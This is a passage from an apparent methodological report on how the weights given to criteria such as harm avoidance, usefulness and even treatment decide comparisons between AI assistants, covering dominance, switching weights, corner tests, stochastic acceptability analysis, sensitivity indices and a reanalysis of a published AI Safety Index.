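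Evaluators can ask people to choose between examples instead of stating numerical weights. Each choice rules out part of the weight space. Someone who prefers A to B must have weights that score A higher than B, which leaves 59.1% of the triangle. An evaluator who uses that choice to define the set of reasonable weights can't then present A's win as a finding.

Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people, using up to four of each person's past choices between responses with different strengths. No weights fitted the choices of two people. For the other 78, the weights that fitted their choices settled 110 comparisons that dominance had left open. People had named an overall winner in 106 of these, and the verdict contradicted them in 16 (15%). A few choices evidently narrowed the weights enough to produce verdicts without reliably capturing what people valued.

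Which weights count as reasonable also depends on whom the evaluator asks. The Government Analysis Function advises that it is often appropriate to have only people with a strategic view of the whole problem set the weights. That makes sense for a department choosing between its own projects, but at an AI company it could let senior managers define which values count as reasonable in judging their own product.

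### People change their answers

All these methods assume that a person's weights are stable enough to record. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tested this with 1,649 American adults. Participants judged how an AI assistant should act when two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) conflict. Each of the ten pairs had one scenario, which participants saw twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

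In the scenario that set honesty against equity, 26.7% switched sides. A student was writing about racial achievement gaps, and the question was whether the assistant should cover contested research that others often cite to justify discrimination. Even in the most stable scenario, about a user who wants to resign after a bad day at work, 11.5% switched.

Mitic and colleagues interpret the switches as a sign that people were nearly indifferent. Participants took an average of nine seconds longer on pairs where they switched, which supports that interpretation over carelessness. Someone choosing at random would repeat their first answer half the time, so the share of people with no settled preference between honesty and equity in that scenario could be as high as 53%. But no scenario appeared twice in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of order from changes that would have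 happened anyway.

Near-indifference matters when an evaluator turns a choice into a constraint on the weights. A person torn between harm avoidance and usefulness might put harm avoidance first on one reading and usefulness first on the next, and A's share would then fall from 94.7% to 23.4%. It would be safer to record that the two weights are close and allow either one to be larger.

The same data also cast doubt on agreed rankings of values. Among the 504 participants who gave consistent answers on all ten pairs, Mitic and colleagues found that only 22.6% made choices that fitted a single ranking of the five values, about twice the rate expected by chance. The others made circular choices, such as preferring safety to honesty, honesty to autonomy, and autonomy to safety. This need not be irrational, since each pair came with a different story and people may reasonably care more about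 autonomy in satire than in medicine. But it suggests that an abstract ranking of values may not predict how people judge particular cases.

Preferences also change over days. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI-26), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and some cases came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, most often when each patient had several advantages.

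The importance people gave to the features also shifted. Some participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, while others kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. Part of the second pattern may be estimation error, because each session's weights came from only 60 answers.

Keswani and colleagues ask which preferences an AI system should follow when a person's earlier and later ones differ. The later weights have a better claim if the person has thought harder about the cases, but the earlier ones may if the person was tired by then. Choices alone usually can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend asking for reasons too. An evaluator who has only choices could treat both sets of weights as reasonable. It would be easy for an evaluator to pick whichever session gives the verdict they prefer, and hard for an outsider to detect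 this.

### Weights from a representative public

An evaluator could survey the public instead of relying on a committee. This assumes that the evaluator has chosen the right public, sampled it well and found a fair way to combine thousands of answers into one set of weights.

The study by Mitic and colleagues shows how much depends on that last step. Of its participants, 32.6% put safety first, 22.6% honesty, 19.2% autonomy, 18.1% helpfulness and 7.6% equity. Averaging hides these differences, giving equity a weight of 0.16 and each of the other four values about 0.20. A narrow range around the average would therefore represent a near-equal balance that many participants don't hold. Admitting everyone's weights would produce a much larger set and fewer robust verdicts. A rule that dropped the most unusual tenth of respondents could remove everyone who put equity first.

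The survey method also limits how extreme a person's weights can be. A value's weight was its share of the person's consistent choices, and each value appeared in four of the ten pairs. Someone who answered consistently and chose safety every time it appeared would get a safety weight of 0.4, even if they would give up everything else for it. The weights measure how often a person chose each value, not how much of one value they would trade for another. The respondents were also Americans recruited online and balanced by political identity, so their average weights don't represent the United States, let alone humanity.

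Philosophers disagree about whose values should count. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) describes some who would consult the users and subjects of a measure and others who prefer to consult the wider public, partly because tailoring measures to particular groups could weaken trust in science. For an AI tutor, the first group might ask students and teachers, while the second might survey the wider public.

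### Is there room for values in measurement?

Ohnesorge thinks both camps have overlooked how hard it is to quantify something. In his sense, this requires scientists to be justified in using a scale on which differences are comparable, as a rise of five degrees is the same at any point on a thermometer. Physical scientists have often needed decades or centuries to build such scales. People who want to fit measures to stakeholders' values assume that several workable scales exist, so that each group can have one that suits it. Ohnesorge finds no evidence for this assumption. Its supporters mostly point to measures of well-being and mental health, but nobody has shown that well-being and mental health are quantities in the required sense.

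Ohnesorge's counterexample is the size of earthquakes. Early intensity scales ranked an earthquake's effects at each location, using signs from instrument readings to general panic. Residents helped collect the reports, and the resulting maps showed which areas were dangerous. But the steps on these scales were not equal in size. In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a magnitude scale, and a later scale measured the physical event at the fault. Seismologists could now compare earthquakes across the world, but a single number for each earthquake was of little use to residents who wanted to know how badly their own town would shake. To get a true quantity, scientists had to redefine earthquake size to suit theory and set aside stakeholders' concerns. Ohnesorge concludes that people who want measures to follow stakeholders' values will often have to give up either that demand or quantification.

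For alignment, the best reply is that the weights can be part of the verdict without being part of the measurement. Two people can accept all nine scores of A, B and C and still combine them differently, without either claiming to have found the true scale of alignment. Seismology offers some support for this. Ohnesorge notes that researchers in this century revived intensity reports to reduce earthquake risk. They didn't need to change the physical scale, because different purposes called for different information.

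Ohnesorge could answer that weighting the parts of a composite is a choice within measurement, and he lists the weights in a well-being index as an example. That seems right when an evaluator publishes S(w) as a system's degree of alignment. It is a weaker objection to the statement that A beats B for anyone who gives usefulness the lowest weight, because that statement doesn't treat alignment as a single quantity. His case against the general assumption also rests mainly on one science, so it shows at most that the assumption sometimes fails.

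The reply doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a weighted sum treats a rise in harm avoidance from 0.70 to 0.80 as worth the same as one from 0.85 to 0.95, and people may disagree. The Government Analysis Function suggests asking people which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then adjusting the scale so that this level gets the halfway score. In its example of a call system, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. Value judgements then affect the scores as well as the weights, so the evaluator needs to test both.

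### Vetoes

Some people would reject an assistant that falls below a certain level of harm avoidance, however useful it is. A weighted sum can't express this view, because if usefulness has any weight, enough of it can make up for a small loss of harm avoidance.

Suppose someone's minimum for harm avoidance is 0.80, and above that line they care a good deal about usefulness. Consider two choices between assistants that are equal on even treatment:

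- One assistant scores 0.79 on harm avoidance and 1.00 on usefulness, the other 0.81 and 0.10. The person picks the second because only it clears the line. To match this, harm avoidance would need more than 45 times the weight of usefulness.
- One assistant scores 0.99 and 0.10, the other 0.81 and 0.90. Both clear the line, so the person picks the second for its usefulness. To match this, harm avoidance would need less than 4.5 times the weight of usefulness.

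No weight vector satisfies both conditions, although the person's view is clear and consistent. Pan and colleagues therefore say vetoes need rules separate from the weights. The Treasury supplement has such a rule, which removes options that miss a minimum standard before weighting begins.

Some people who refuse to trade have misunderstood the question, and others may be bargaining, so a refusal does not always indicate a veto. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to take notice when a participant answers "it depends", because the value of one criterion may then depend on the level of another. For example, a user might care about usefulness only once an assistant is reasonably safe. Asking about specific levels can help distinguish a firm limit from a very high weight, because a person with a firm limit will keep refusing however much usefulness is offered.

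Vetoes are as open to abuse as weights. A minimum of 0.80 on harm avoidance removes B and C, so A wins whatever the weights. A minimum of 0.65 on usefulness instead removes A and C, so B wins. Either minimum might sound sensible to someone who hadn't seen the scores, so the evaluator should set any minimums, and the bounds on the weights, before the results come in.

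## Testing a verdict against every admissible weight

Unless the admissible set is a single point, it contains infinitely many weight vectors, so an evaluator can't try them one by one. When the total score is a weighted sum, a few calculations cover them all. Let dₖ be A's lead over B on criterion *k*. The gap between their totals is then

S_A(w) − S_B(w) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

The leads on each criterion are fixed, so A's overall lead over B is linear in the weights. Moving 0.01 of weight from usefulness to harm avoidance adds 0.005 to A's lead, whatever the weights were before. The weights that produce a tie form a straight line across the triangle, or a flat boundary if there are more than three criteria, with A winning on one side and B on the other. The line runs between two edges of the triangle, from usefulness 0.40 and harm avoidance 0.60 to usefulness 0.318 and even treatment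 0.682.

Passes and rankings also reduce to comparisons between two systems. Because the weights sum to 1, an imaginary assistant that scores 0.75 on every criterion always totals 0.75, and A passes if its total is at least as high. A ranking of *n* systems is *n* − 1 comparisons between neighbours. Chen and Jagadish point out in *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) that the weights producing a given ranking form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. So if two stakeholders' weights give the same ranking, every weighted average of them does too.

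### Dominance

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that option A scores at least as high as option B under every possible weight vector only if it does so on every criterion. If A scores lower on even one criterion, B scores higher overall when that criterion gets all the weight. Conversely, if A scores at least as high on every criterion, no weighting can put it behind B.

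A leads C by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15 on the three criteria, and B leads C by 0.05, 0.35 and 0.01, so C comes last under every weighting. C also fails under every weighting, because its best score on any criterion is 0.70. A and B each lead the other on at least one criterion, so neither dominates.

Dominance also holds under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Min-max scaling widened A's lead over B, but no order-preserving rescaling could move C out of last place.

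A dominance test has to allow for noise in the scores. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of 9,455 correct programs written by 13 language models. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other significantly beat on any of the three measures, so no weighting of them clearly favors another model. But this result depends on which criteria are included. On one of the two problem sets, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest Python and PHP, while GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code in the other five languages. A developer who treats speed in each language as a separate criterion therefore has to choose weights, as does one who adds price per token, since GPT-6 Astra's is among the highest.

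*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method for finding every undominated model from people's votes between pairs of responses. The method estimates how often each model beats a randomly chosen opponent on each criterion. It stops testing a model once there is enough evidence to tell whether that model is dominated, and uses the remaining votes for closer cases. Under the paper's statistical model of voting, the final list is correct with a probability the evaluator sets in advance. On votes collected up to July 2025, the list contained three models when the criteria were coding, mathematics and following instructions.

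They remove a model only if another is better on every criterion, which is stricter than the usual definition of dominance. They do this because a user might care only about a criterion on which the two models tie, and would then have no performance reason to reject either.

An undominated system can still rank below another system under every weighted sum. Suppose a middling assistant scores 0.84 on harm avoidance, 0.74 on usefulness and 0.72 on even treatment. Neither A nor B dominates it, but the averages of their scores are higher on all three criteria, at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.73. So at least one of A and B beats it under any weights.

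*Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) describes a search for the weights that give a country its best possible rank in the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets users set their own weights. The same search can find a country's worst rank, and the gap between the two shows how much its position depends on the weights. The middling assistant's best possible rank is second. A developer could use such a search to pick flattering weights. *Rank-optimal weighting* suggests a more honest use, in which countries identify the immigrants whose priorities they suit. An AI developer could likewise say which users its system is best for.

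### Switching weights

To find where a verdict reverses as one weight changes, the evaluator first needs a rule for how the others adjust. Suppose they share what is left in fixed proportions, and let *r* be A's average lead on them, weighted in those proportions. If criterion *k* has weight *t*, the gap between A and B is t·dₖ + (1 − t)·r, which is zero when

t = r / (r − dₖ).

This is the switching weight. It lies between 0 and 1 only if A is ahead on criterion *k* and behind on the rest, or the reverse. For usefulness, dₖ is −0.30. If the other two weights stay equal, *r* is (0.20 + 0.14)/2 = 0.17, so the switching weight is 0.17/0.47, or 36.2%. The table gives the switching weight for each criterion.

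| Criterion | Switching weight | Change from equal weights | A leads when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 36.2% | +2.8 points | lower |
| Harm avoidance | 28.6% | −4.8 points | higher |
| Even treatment | 26.3% | −7.0 points | higher |

A's win at equal weights is therefore fragile, especially to a small increase in the weight on usefulness. The point at which B overtakes A also depends on how the remaining weight is shared. A leads until usefulness reaches 40% if the rest all goes to harm avoidance, but only until 31.8% if it all goes to even treatment. Every other split gives a figure in between, so A always wins when usefulness counts for less than 31.8% and B always wins when it counts for more than 40%. An evaluator who reports a single switching weight should say how the other weights moved.

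The pass verdicts are less sensitive to the weights. With the other two weights equal, A scores 0.875 − 0.275*u* and passes until the usefulness weight, *u*, reaches 45.5%. B scores 0.705 + 0.195*u* and passes from 23.1% upwards. Both therefore pass when *u* is between 23.1% and 45.5%, a range that includes equal weights. An evaluator who only needs to know whether each assistant is good enough can be much less precise about the weights than one who needs to know which is better.

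Some published formulas express the switching point as a percentage change, which can confuse comparisons between studies. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) ranks 85 retired American coal sites and computes, for all 3,570 pairs, the smallest percentage change in each weight that would reverse the order of the two sites. The formula divides the gap in total score by the gap on the criterion, then by the current weight. For A and B at equal weights, the weight on usefulness has to rise by 0.0133/0.30 = 0.044, or 13% of its current value, to 0.378. The three weights then sum to 1.044, and dividing 0.378 by that sum gives 0.362, the switching weight in the table.

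### Corner points

Changing one weight at a time can miss a reversal that occurs only when two weights change together in a particular way. If the admissible set has straight edges, an evaluator can cover all of it by checking only the corners. The difference between A's and B's weighted scores is linear in the weights, so it takes its lowest value at a corner, and if A beats B at every corner, it also beats B everywhere else in the set.

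The corners depend on how the evaluator described the admissible weights. The table lists the corners for three descriptions, with weights in the order harm avoidance, usefulness, and even treatment.

| Admissible weights | Corners | A's lead at each corner |
|---|---|---|
| No weight above 0.40 | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.076, −0.012, −0.024 |
| Harm avoidance first, then even treatment, then usefulness | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.200, 0.170, 0.013 |
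| Harm avoidance first, then usefulness, then even treatment | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.200, −0.050, 0.013 |

Only the middle description gives a robust verdict. Under the last one, A wins at two of the three corners, and checking only equal weights and full weight on harm avoidance would have missed B's win.

Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, work out the corners of the set of admissible weights when every criterion has the same minimum and maximum weight. They favour such bounds because putting all the weight on one criterion defeats the purpose of measuring several. A maximum can also imply an unstated minimum. If three weights sum to 1 and none may exceed 0.40, each must be at least 0.20, because the other two can total at most 0.80.

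The number of corners is often small. When Pan and colleagues kept each of four weights between 0.20 and 0.40, the admissible set had four corners, each with one criterion at 0.40 and the rest at 0.20. But the number can grow quickly. With 20 criteria and weights between 0.025 and 0.075, Seth and McGillivray's formula gives 184,756 corners.

An evaluator who sets only a minimum and maximum for each weight can find the worst case for A without listing every corner. The evaluator first gives every criterion its minimum weight, then adds the remaining weight to the criterion on which A does worst against B, moving to the next worst whenever one reaches its maximum. With bounds of 0.20 and 0.40, this raises the weight on usefulness to 0.40, then does the same for even treatment, which gives the corner where A trails by 0.024. For more complicated constraints, standard linear programming software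 finds the worst corner, even with hundreds of criteria.

If the admissible weights are those of five stakeholders and every compromise between them, the evaluator can simply test the five.

### The nearest reversal

A failed corner test shows that some admissible weights reverse the verdict, but the weights at the worst corner may be far from anyone's actual view. Barron and Schmidt (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models*, therefore calculate the closest weights at which a rival option ties with the leading one. Ringuest (1997) similarly judges a decision's sensitivity by the weights another option would need to become preferred.

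In the least-squares version, the evaluator starts from weights w⁰ and looks for the weights *w* that minimise

(w₁ − w₁⁰)² + … + (wₙ − wₙ⁰)²,

subject to the weights summing to 1, none being negative, and A and B having equal totals. If *G* is A's lead at the starting weights and d̄ is the plain average of the dₖ, the solution is

wₖ = wₖ⁰ − G(dₖ − d̄) / Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²,

provided that no weight comes out negative. If one does, the evaluator needs a numerical solver.

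From equal weights, the nearest tie is at 31.7% for harm avoidance, 36.1% for usefulness and 32.2% for even treatment. Few people could say why they prefer equal weights to these. From weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the nearest tie is at 42.5%, 37.6% and 19.9%, and a person with firm priorities would probably notice that change.

"Nearest" can also be defined in different ways. Barron and Schmidt's other version starts from equal weights and uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. It gives the same tie to within a tenth of a point. Minimising the total weight moved would instead shift a little over 2.6 points from harm avoidance to usefulness and leave the weight on even treatment unchanged.

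Barron and Schmidt also let the evaluator require a winning margin, which is sensible because a tie gives little reason to switch products. For B to lead by 0.05, the nearest set of weights has usefulness at 46.6%.

If only some weights are admissible, the search for a tie should be limited to them. An unrestricted search that stops at the nearest tie may find one outside the admissible set and miss a more distant one inside it, which can make a fragile verdict look safe.

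Foster and his co-authors measure distance in another way, which gives a score from 0 to 1. They shrink the whole weight space towards the starting weights and find the largest version in which the verdict never reverses. Its size, as a fraction of the full space's width, is

robustness = lead at the starting weights / (lead at the starting weights + largest possible deficit).

A leads B by 0.0133 at equal weights and trails by at most 0.30, when all the weight is on usefulness, so the verdict's robustness is 4.3%. A verdict based on dominance has a robustness of 100%.

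They applied this to the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2004, which then weighted health, education and living standards equally. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and was ahead on all three criteria. Ireland led Canada by the same amount but trailed on health, and its lead had a robustness of 14.3%. Iceland's lead over the United States was twice as large, but its robustness was still only 27.9%. The size of a lead at the chosen weights is a poor guide to whether it would hold under other weights. Across 177 countries, 69.7% of comparisons held under every weight vector, but among the top ten countries only four of 45 did. Leaderboards of AI systems probably have the same problem, since the systems people most want to compare usually have similar scores.

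### Where the straight boundary fails

All these tests assume a weighted sum, but some evaluations combine scores differently. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, uses a harmonic mean (the number of criteria divided by the sum of 1/score), which penalises low scores. The seven criteria have equal nominal weights of about 0.14, but a small change in a low score moves the total more than the same change in a high one. Two criteria had effective weights of 0.29 and 0.26 when averaged over 42 models.

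For A and B, the choice of rule reverses the verdict at equal weights.

| Rule | A | B | Usefulness weight at which B takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.783 | 0.770 | 36.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.770 | 0.764 | 34.6% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.756 | 0.758 | 32.9% |
| Lowest score only | 0.60 | 0.66 | B always leads |

B gains because its weakest score, 0.66 on even treatment, is higher than A's 0.60 on usefulness. Changing the rule mattered less on *PRISM-VLM*, where the same model led under every rule tested and the same four models filled the top four places except when only the lowest score counted.

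The tests also work with geometric and harmonic means. As Foster and his co-authors note, taking logarithms turns a geometric mean into a weighted sum, and replacing each score with its reciprocal does the same for a harmonic mean. The boundary is still straight, so an evaluator can transform the scores and test the corners as before.

Under other rules, the verdict can change inside the set of admissible weights even when it is the same at every corner. Suppose an evaluator multiplies each assistant's shortfall from a perfect score on each criterion by that criterion's weight, and judges the assistant by its largest weighted shortfall. One stakeholder puts 0.65 on harm avoidance and 0.35 on usefulness. A's largest weighted shortfall is then 0.140 and B's is 0.163, so A wins. Another stakeholder puts 0.40 on usefulness and 0.60 on even treatment, and A wins again, by 0.160 to 0.204. If the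 two compromise on weights halfway between theirs, A's largest weighted shortfall is 0.150 and B's is 0.102, so B wins. An evaluator who uses such a rule therefore has to search the inside of the set as well as check its corners.

Dominance becomes rare when there are many criteria. If each system's lead on each criterion were an independent coin toss, one of two systems would dominate the other 25% of the time with three criteria and 0.2% of the time with ten. Dominance is more common than that in practice, because a system that scores well on one criterion tends to score well on others, but every added criterion gives the weaker system another chance to lead on at least one.

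Measuring how much of the weight space supports a verdict is much harder than checking whether all of it does. Chen and Jagadish prove that computing the exact share that supports a full ranking becomes intractable as the number of criteria grows, so evaluators estimate it by sampling.

### The AI Safety Index

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes enough detail for outsiders to try some of these tests. It rates companies' safety practices, such as testing, governance and openness, not the alignment of any model. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies after reviewing evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

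| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 (D−) |
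| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 (F) |

The grades use the American points scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. For example, an A is worth 4.0, an A− 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0. Each domain score is the average of the grades from the reviewers who covered that domain, and the overall score is the equally weighted average of the six domain scores. Within a domain, reviewers applied "discretionary weights", emphasising whichever indicators they thought most important.

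In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. These three companies also match or beat the other six in every domain. Among all nine companies, one dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs, so most of the ranking hardly depends on the domain weights.

The comparison between Meta and Alibaba Cloud is one of the five exceptions. Meta is behind by one point on current harms, a domain that covers safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use, and ahead by an average of 0.64 on the other five domains. The switching weight is therefore 0.64/1.64, so Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta once current harms count for more than about 39%, if the other domains share the remaining weight equally. Current harms would count for only 16.7% under equal weights, and 24% if each domain were weighted by its number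 of indicators. But someone who cares mainly about harm that AI is already doing could reasonably choose a weight above 39%.

These results are approximate because the letter grades are rounded averages. The overall grades are rounded down, since 2.28 appears as a C although it is much closer to a C+. If the domain grades are also rounded down, Alibaba Cloud's lead on current harms could be between 0.7 and 1.3 points. Given the overall scores, the switching weight would then be between about 38% and 50%.

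Rounding scores to letter grades can make one company appear to dominate another when it doesn't. Alibaba Cloud has the same grade as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in governance, so going by the grades, it should rank higher under any weights. But Z.ai's overall score is higher, 0.88 to 0.87, so Z.ai must be ahead in at least one domain where their grades are the same.

Matching letter grades also hide a difference at the top of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute says that OpenAI leads there. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4. Given the overall scores, risk assessment would need more than about 57% of the weight to put OpenAI first if the other domains shared the rest equally. A smaller share could be enough if most of the remaining weight went to existential safety, where both companies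 have a D+ and may be nearly level. Google DeepMind could also be slightly ahead of OpenAI on current harms or information sharing, where their grades match.

Readers can change the weights on the six domains but not on the indicators inside them, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. One reviewer may have based a company's current-harms grade mostly on benchmark results and another mostly on military contracts, and readers could not tell this from the published average.

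## Sampling the weights to see how often a verdict holds

A corner test can show that a verdict fails somewhere in the admissible set, but not whether it fails under half of the weights or one in a thousand. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) estimates how much of the set supports each outcome. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) developed it in *SMAA* for groups whose members have not stated their preferences. The analyst works out which weights would make each option win, instead of asking people for weights and then computing a winner.

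### Drawing, ranking and counting

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector at random from the admissible set.
2. Compute every system's total under those weights and rank the systems.
3. Record the rank each system took, and store the weights under the name of the winner.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then divide each count by the number of draws.

*New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) describes a simple way to draw three weights evenly from the whole triangle of possible weights. The analyst picks two random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and takes the three gaps they leave in that interval as the weights. For example, 0.31 and 0.74 give weights of 0.31 on harm avoidance, 0.43 on usefulness and 0.26 on even treatment. With these weights, B scores 0.79, A 0.76 and C 0.62, so this draw counts as a first place for B.

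If people agree on an order of importance, the analyst sorts each randomly drawn set of weights into that order. If they set a maximum weight, the analyst discards draws that exceed it. About 9,600 draws are enough to estimate the share that supports any given verdict to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many criteria there are.

The most important output is rank acceptability, the share of admissible weights under which a system takes a given rank. For system *i* and rank *r*,

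b(i, r) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all weights w that give system i rank r,

where f(w) is the probability density of the draws. With draws spread evenly over the whole triangle, the three assistants need no sampling. The line of ties cuts off the usefulness corner at 60% of the way along one edge and 68.2% along the other, so B wins in 0.60 × 0.682 = 0.409 of the triangle.

| Assistant | First | Second | Third | Central weights (harm avoidance, usefulness, even treatment) |
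|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.591 | 0.409 | 0 | 0.43, 0.17, 0.41 |
| B | 0.409 | 0.591 | 0 | 0.20, 0.57, 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

The central weight vector in the last column is the average of all the weights that put a system first:

wᶜ(i) = (1 / b(i, 1)) × ∫ w f(w) dw, over all weights w that put system i first.

Averaging the weights that favour each system gives a profile of its typical supporter. A's typical supporter gives harm avoidance and even treatment nearly equal weight, and usefulness about a sixth of the total. B's typical supporter gives usefulness more than half. Readers can compare these profiles with their own priorities without stating exact weights. But an average doesn't describe every supporter, and A's also include people who care only about harm avoidance.

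The pairwise winning index compares two systems and ignores the rest:

p(i, k) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all weights w under which system i scores higher than system k.

Here p(A, B) is 0.591, the same as A's first-rank acceptability, because C never outranks A when A beats B. With more systems the two figures can differ, since a system may beat most rivals most of the time but seldom come first.

Looking only at first places can favour extreme options, so *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method to all ranks, which helps identify good compromises. In an example from *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2013), a school dean must choose one of eight students for a scholarship based on their marks in mathematics, physics and literature. Over 100,000 draws, one student came first 53.6% of the time but finished between fourth and seventh 10.1% of the time. Another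 came first 45.3% of the time and never finished below third. A dean who wanted a choice that few people would strongly oppose might prefer the student who came first less often.

Corrente and colleagues also warn that a system that wins in 100% of draws may not win under every possible set of weights. If a rival wins with 0.03% of the possible weights, a sample of 9,604 draws will miss this about one time in 18. For a weighted sum, a corner test can determine whether the system always wins.

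### Separating noise from disagreement about values

Suppose again that the scores of A, B and C are estimates, each from 400 independent test prompts. SMAA can then draw new scores along with each new set of weights, using a distribution that reflects the error in the test. A's first-rank acceptability comes to 0.589, almost the same as before. But we can't tell from this pooled figure whether B's wins come from people who value usefulness or from an unlucky choice of prompts.

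To tell them apart, the analyst can compare the lead with its standard error for each weight vector. A leads by more than 1.96 standard errors under about 49% of the weights, and B does under about 32%. Under the other 19%, neither leads by that much. With 40,000 prompts per score, that share would shrink to about 2%, but A and B would still each win under a large share of the weights.

SMAA has its own measure of this, the confidence factor. It is the probability that a system comes first at its own central weights when the scores vary:

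pᶜ(i) = P(system i ranks first, given weights wᶜ(i)).

With 400 prompts, the confidence factors of A and B are both above 0.999, so each is a secure choice for its typical supporter. With only 25 prompts, both would fall to about 0.91. Tervonen advises against choosing an option with a low confidence factor and suggests collecting better data if the option still looks attractive.

The errors in different scores may also be related. If A and B answer the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so it affects the gap between them less. Tervonen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared ten elevator systems for a high-rise building. They simulated the same passengers for every system and drew the performance scores from a joint distribution, because separate draws would have biased the results. They then ruled out half of the systems for their low confidence factors.

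### Which weight drives the result

An evaluator may also want to know which weight people most need to discuss. Variance-based sensitivity analysis answers this by dividing up the variance of a result, such as A's lead over B. The usual measures are Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. As *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) explains, a first-order index is the share of the variance that one input causes on its own. For a result *Y* and weight *wₖ*,

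Sₖ = Var(E[Y | wₖ]) / Var(Y).

A total index also counts the input's interactions with the others. It is the share of variance that remains, on average, once all the other inputs are known:

Tₖ = E[Var(Y | all other weights)] / Var(Y).

Both indices rely on the inputs varying independently, which weights can't do if they must sum to 1. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that when inputs depend on each other, the first-order indices can add up to more than the whole variance, and the total indices can add up to less. Both happen for A's lead over B when the weights are spread evenly over the triangle.

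| Weight | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.99 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Even treatment | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

The total indices are all zero because any two weights determine the third. Taken literally, they would mean that no weight matters.

Shapley effects, which Art Owen proposed in 2014, avoid this problem. A weight's Shapley effect is the share of the variance that learning it removes, averaged over all the orders in which the weights could be learned one at a time. The effects always sum to 1. The indices in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) also sum to 1, but some can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret.

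An evaluator can also replace the weights with two quantities that do vary independently, such as the weight on usefulness and the fraction of the remaining weight that goes to harm avoidance. The weight on usefulness then accounts for 98.8% of the variance, the split of the remainder for 1.1%, and their interaction for 0.1%. But the breakdown depends on which criterion the evaluator separates out first. If the evaluator starts with even treatment, its weight accounts for 16.1% of the variance, the split between the other two criteria for 74.5%, and the interaction for 9.3%. Switching weights have the same problem.

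Because these quantities are independent, they also work with standard software. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), the most widely used procedures for estimating Sobol' indices can't handle dependent inputs.

A weight can strongly affect the size of a lead without changing the winner, as in any comparison between A and C. To study how the weights affect the verdict, the evaluator can set *Y* to 1 when A wins and 0 when B does. The first-order index for usefulness is then 0.93, so usefulness is still the weight to discuss first.

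### A share of the weight space is not a share of people

A's first-rank acceptability of 0.591 is the share of possible weightings that rank A first, not the share of people who would prefer A. If 70% of users had priorities like those of B's typical supporter, at least 70% would prefer B, but A's acceptability would still be 0.591. Real priorities are uneven. With five values and evenly spread weights, each value would come first in 20% of draws, but in the survey by Mitic and colleagues, over four times as many people put safety first as equity.

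The result of spreading the draws evenly depends on what the evaluator spreads them over, so an even spread is less neutral than it may seem when nobody knows what people's weights are.

| How the evaluator draws the weights | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, for the raw scores | 59.1% | 40.9% |
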